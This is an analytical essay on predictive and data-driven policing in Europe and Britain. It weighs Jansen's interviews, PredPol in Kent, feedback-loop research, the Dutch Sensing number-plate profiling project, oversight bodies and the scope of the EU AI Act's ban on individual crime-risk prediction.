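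Jansen's interviews are good evidence of what police think will win public trust. She did not measure whether using data makes people trust the police more, so the public's response is less certain.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Kent Police introduced PredPol across the county in 2013, after a four-month trial during which street violence fell by 6%. Crime rose in the first year of full use, and police said that officers had not known how to use the software. KentOnline reports that PredPol cost £100,000 a year and that a review of its cost and effectiveness led the force to drop it. Superintendent John Phillips said the system had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but that it was harder to show that police had used the information to reduce crime, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*.

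Phillips also said that the software had suited an earlier focus on neighbourhood policing, and that the force now had a new model centred on victims and witnesses. This fits Jansen's view that a tool's value depends on what the organisation wants at the time. Privacy International (2019) reported that Kent was looking to create its own version, so the force had not given up on prediction. The optimisation logic helps explain that continued interest, but any explanation of why Kent ended the contract must include cost.

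The two explanations are harder to separate in general. In the thesis, Jansen acknowledges that practitioners mentioned efficiency throughout the interviews and that this partly supports the usual explanation. Her 2024 article goes further and argues that predictive identification is about neither prediction nor efficiency, yet it draws on the same twelve interviews about risk scoring. In one of them, a district chief said that nobody in the police would want a domestic violence tool unless its developers could show what the violence cost society.

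Jansen's explanation is hard to separate from the efficiency explanation, partly because "optimisation" can cover almost any improvement. If slow photo searches are an organisational problem, Catch fits both equally well. Other cases help distinguish them. A force that cared only about efficiency would probably have started with a more pressing problem than the one West Midlands Police chose, and would not have publicised an airport system that it rarely checked. These cases support the thesis's claim that efficiency is only part of the explanation, but they do not justify dismissing efficiency.

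Other European research mostly agrees with this more modest claim. Jansen notes Egbert and Leese's finding that forecasts do not have to be true to shape police operations, and that disappointing results did not end police interest in data. *The Digital Leviathan* reports that Danish police promoted POL-INTEL as a "super weapon" and a "quantum leap", which fits Jansen's point that police want to look modern. However, these studies concern location forecasts and a data platform, so they are less direct evidence about why police score people.

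Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey's research in Britain found officers resisting predictive systems that their forces had introduced. The reasons that managers and specialists gave Jansen can explain why a force starts a project, but officers on the street may have different reasons for using or ignoring the results.

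## Who is harmed, and who can hold the police to account?

The police talked to Jansen about their organisation and its image, while the civic actors she interviewed talked about the people police stop, list or watch. Discrimination came up in every interview with civic actors. The best-known explanation of how a data tool can discriminate is the feedback loop.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts have the same amount of offending, but police send seven of their ten patrols to the first and three to the second. If each patrol records five offences, the records show 35 offences in the first district and 15 in the second. Software that allocates patrols according to these records will again send seven and three. The gap in the records comes only from where the officers were, yet it seems to justify the split. If managers react to the gap by moving one more patrol to the first district,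 the next records will show 40 offences there and 10 in the second.

Lum and Isaac make this argument in *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of PredPol that used drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests there were about 200 times more common in two largely poor, non-white areas than elsewhere, while health survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac ran the police records through PredPol's published algorithm, which would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted crime in the same places with steadily greater confidence.

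PredPol's defenders reply that the company does not forecast drug crime or use arrests. Its forecasts cover crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are. Suppose that residents of each imaginary district also report 40 burglaries. The recorded totals are now 75 and 55, and the first district's share falls from 70% to 58%. If police keep following the records, the gap will go on shrinking.

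That result depends on the two districts having equal crime. In a more general model, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) found that residents' reports weaken the loop but do not remove it unless police also correct the data they feed into the system.

Victims' reports can be skewed too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated forecasts for Bogotá using a survey of how often victims in each district went to the police. The forecasts moved hotspots away from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting, so some places would get too many police and others too few. Uneven reporting need not work against minorities. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported assaults between Black people more often than any other kind.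 *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), on Baltimore, notes that the direction of the bias could flip over a longer run.

The best field evidence comes from researchers with ties to PredPol. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm does not seem to have made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. However, both could have been biased, and the trial did not count stops that ended without an arrest.

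The feedback loop is therefore probably much weaker for burglary maps such as those of CAS than the Oakland study suggests. The reply about victims is less reassuring when police score people, because those scores depend largely on whom officers record as suspects.

### Sensing and the two views of discrimination

Jansen's interviewees disagreed about where discrimination comes from. Some blamed particular tools, which may be unlawful as a result. Racial and social justice advocates saw discrimination as part of policing itself, with data as "just another tool in police's armoury". One pointed to the mobile fingerprint scanners used in Britain, which work the same way on everyone but which officers use mostly on the communities they already stop.

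In the Sensing project, Dutch police tried to intercept shoplifters and pickpockets on their way to an outlet centre in Roermond, a small city near the German border. The centre has eight million visitors a year. The project ran from January 2019 to October 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

Cameras recorded the number plate, make, model and colour of passing cars, and software gave each car points for matching a profile. The police kept the details secret, so Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) inferred the likely rules from interviews, articles and news reports. A car could earn points for driving from Germany towards the shopping centre, carrying several people, having a Romanian or German plate, or being a white German rental car. A car with enough points produced a "hit", and officers then decided whether to stop it and check everyone inside.

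The project targeted "mobile banditry", a police term for property crime by travelling foreign groups. The definition excluded Dutch offenders, yet in police figures about 60% of theft suspects at the centre were Dutch and about 22% were Eastern European. Amnesty International concluded that the project discriminated by nationality, and also by ethnicity because the police associated mobile banditry with Roma.

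The justice minister rejected this. In replies quoted by Amnesty International (2021), the minister said that mobile gangs committed a third of the offences in Roermond and came mainly from Britain, Romania and Bulgaria. The minister also said that a foreign plate could not produce a hit by itself, and that police put wrongly stopped cars on a "white list" to avoid stopping them again.

The point about plates is weaker than it sounds, because a plate can decide which car police stop. Suppose a hit takes ten points and two cars have eight each before their plates are counted. If a Romanian plate adds two points, police will stop only the car with that plate. The white list helps people only after police have wrongly stopped them once.

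The benefits were small or unknown. In the last quarter of 2019, the system led to 20 checks, ten of which involved people who fitted the profile. Amnesty International could not establish how many checks had criminal consequences.

Anyone who blames the tool can point to the rule about plates, which a court can examine and the police can delete. By August 2020 the police were considering switching the rule off, after finding that their suspects mostly drove cars with German plates. But without it, the project would still have looked for a crime that, by definition, Dutch people could not commit. Jansen's 2019 argument for putting social justice before technical fairness applies here, because a more accurate profile of "mobile bandits" would not have changed the choice of target.

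The view that discrimination is part of policing explains Sensing better, but it is harder to test and gives little guidance on whether a given tool makes matters worse than officers' own judgement would. Evidence from other countries has the same gap. Statewatch cites a finding by France's human rights ombudsman that police are 20 times more likely to stop young men perceived as Black or Arab than other people. This is strong evidence that biased stops feed police records, but it does not measure how much harm the software adds.

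### The criminal justice trap

Civic actors use the phrase "criminal justice trap" to describe how early contact with the police leads to more. Officers record a young person's stop or caution, the record marks that person as a risk, and the label helps justify the next stop. Relatives may also come under scrutiny, and may feel they have to cooperate to keep receiving help. A community worker told Jansen that such encounters make young people wonder what they have done wrong and whether they belong.

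Supporters of the care and control approach can argue that police attention brings these families help they would not otherwise get. British interviewees doubted this, because austerity had cut the services that were supposed to provide that help. The Top 600's disappointing evaluation also does little to support the argument, though it does not show that being listed makes people reoffend.

Fear that police will flag their children may also discourage families from calling for help. At meetings Jansen attended, people described families who had called the emergency services during domestic violence. Police then added the incident to the children's records and flagged the children as at risk, and the families became reluctant to call again. These stories are second-hand, and nobody has counted such cases. They are plausible, though, because ProKid-12 did use violence at a child's home as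 a warning sign. If the fear is common, it leaves victims in danger and makes police data less accurate, because incidents in the most wary families go unrecorded.

### How good are the safeguards?

Testing a model for bias means comparing its results for different ethnic groups. British forces can do this because they record ethnicity, but most European forces do not routinely record it. The Dutch police don't, so they cannot directly check whether a score affects one group more than others. The test also leaves out the choice of which crimes to model. A burglary model may treat every group equally, while nobody builds a similar model for white-collar crime.

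The Top 600 uses a prosecution threshold, so an arrest alone does not put someone on the list. This protects people whom police often arrest but prosecutors never pursue. The programme's information officer told Jansen that the threshold gave the selection "a certain legitimacy". The threshold does less to address unequal policing, because prosecutors depend largely on the cases police bring them.

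West Midlands has an independent ethics committee of legal, human rights, data protection and police experts, along with community representatives. While the force was developing its model of escalating offenders, the committee asked how up to date the data were, how officers would use the results, and why the model drew on a database in which people of colour were over-represented. Its papers and minutes are public, which makes it the most open of these checks. But it can only advise the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force.

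Data protection authorities have stronger powers, as the Belgian regulator showed when it stopped the trial at Brussels airport. But Jansen found that they more often ask how police may use a tool than whether police should use it at all. In her view, this is because they belong to the same political order as the police. A simpler explanation is that lawmakers asked them to enforce data rules, not to decide what policing is for.

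A regulator also has to know that a project exists to oversee it. The minister said the police had assessed Sensing's effect on data protection and found no high-risk data, so they did not need to consult the Dutch data protection authority. Amnesty International had repeatedly asked for this assessment without receiving it, and the authority had no documents about the project. Amnesty argued that EU law required consultation because the police were scoring people and monitoring public roads on a large scale.

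The minister also cited the public prosecutor's approval of the profile as a safeguard. Amnesty replied that the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2010, in a case about a Dutch publisher, that a prosecutor was not independent enough to provide that kind of safeguard.

Projects labelled as pilots can escape scrutiny more easily. Civic actors told Jansen that police treat pilots as if looser legal standards applied, and don't make clear how long they will last or what they are meant to test. By the time anyone debates the tool, its use has become normal. A small trial can expose a bad tool before it spreads, but only if police measure the results, and they admitted to Amnesty that the design of the Sensing project did not allow them to do so properly.

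The Dutch police's own privacy audit gives reason to doubt that written rules are enough. It covered 36 key data systems, which hold information such as arrests, crime reports, number plates and fingerprints. None complied with the law or with the police's privacy policies. Some breaches may have been minor, and the police had a long-term plan to fix the systems. Still, every tool that draws on these systems uses data that the police were not handling lawfully.

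### Whose complaints count?

Jansen uses the term "politics of injustice" for the unspoken ranking of whose complaints about data-driven policing are heard. She says civic actors see the issue through three lenses. Through the privacy lens, the main problem is how much data the police collect and keep. The human rights lens also covers discrimination, protest and access to justice. Through the race lens, the problem is police power over communities that officers have long treated as suspect, whatever technology they use.

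Jansen's interviewees thought privacy complaints had an advantage over discrimination complaints. A social justice advocate said work without a "digital element" was hard to fund. A legal practitioner said courts often decide a case on privacy grounds and then decline to consider discrimination. Policymakers in Brussels mainly consulted digital rights groups about new technology. One racial justice advocate recalled a digital rights meeting with only one other person of colour, where the white participants seemed to have "just discovered racism".

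Courts have a reasonable motive for deciding cases on the simplest ground, and a privacy ruling can end a system for everyone in it. But police may then build a version with better data protection and the same targets. The evidence for the ranking is limited to the interviewees' experiences, since Jansen did not count grants or judgments. Some racial justice advocates also described their work with digital rights groups as open and welcoming. Amnesty's work on Sensing only partly fits the ranking, because it gave ethnic profiling as much prominence as privacy.

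Campaigners also disagree about whether to reform these systems or reject them. The case for reform is that it can help people now. Politicians who avoid arguments about racism may still enforce data protection law, and deleting a wrong record may spare someone another police stop.

Those who favour refusal reply that safeguards make an unjust system look acceptable, and that correcting its errors can make it more harmful. A digital rights advocate said of surveillance technology that "if it works really well and it's super efficient, it's awful". When critics showed that facial recognition made more mistakes with some groups, police responded by investing in more accurate systems. An anti-discrimination advocate felt caught between the two positions, winning a few protections while helping to normalise institutional racism.

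The better choice probably depends on the tool. Refusal makes sense for Sensing, because the target itself was discriminatory. It is harder to defend for a model like Hampshire's, where failing to recognise a dangerous partner could also lead to someone's death.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

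The ban covers only predictions about people, not forecasts about places, such as those CAS produces. Statewatch reports that police use or have used location forecasts in all four countries it studied. Some of these systems rate places by features such as benches, fast-food outlets and metro stations. Statewatch argues that they raise the same bias problems as systems based on crime records, and wants governments to ban them too.

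Lists based on fixed rules, such as the Top 600, probably fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Sensing may also have fallen outside the Act if police set the points themselves, even though it singled people out by where their cars came from. This gap could be large, because Statewatch finds that most automated systems used by European police and criminal justice authorities rely on classic statistics, not AI. Some statistical models may still count as AI, since they learn their weights from data.

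The word "solely" limits the ban further. A risk score that also uses facts about a person's past offences may be legal but "high-risk", a category with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until then, people the police score must rely mainly on data protection and equality law, which is hard to use if they do not know they have a score. The Act does not apply to police in Britain.
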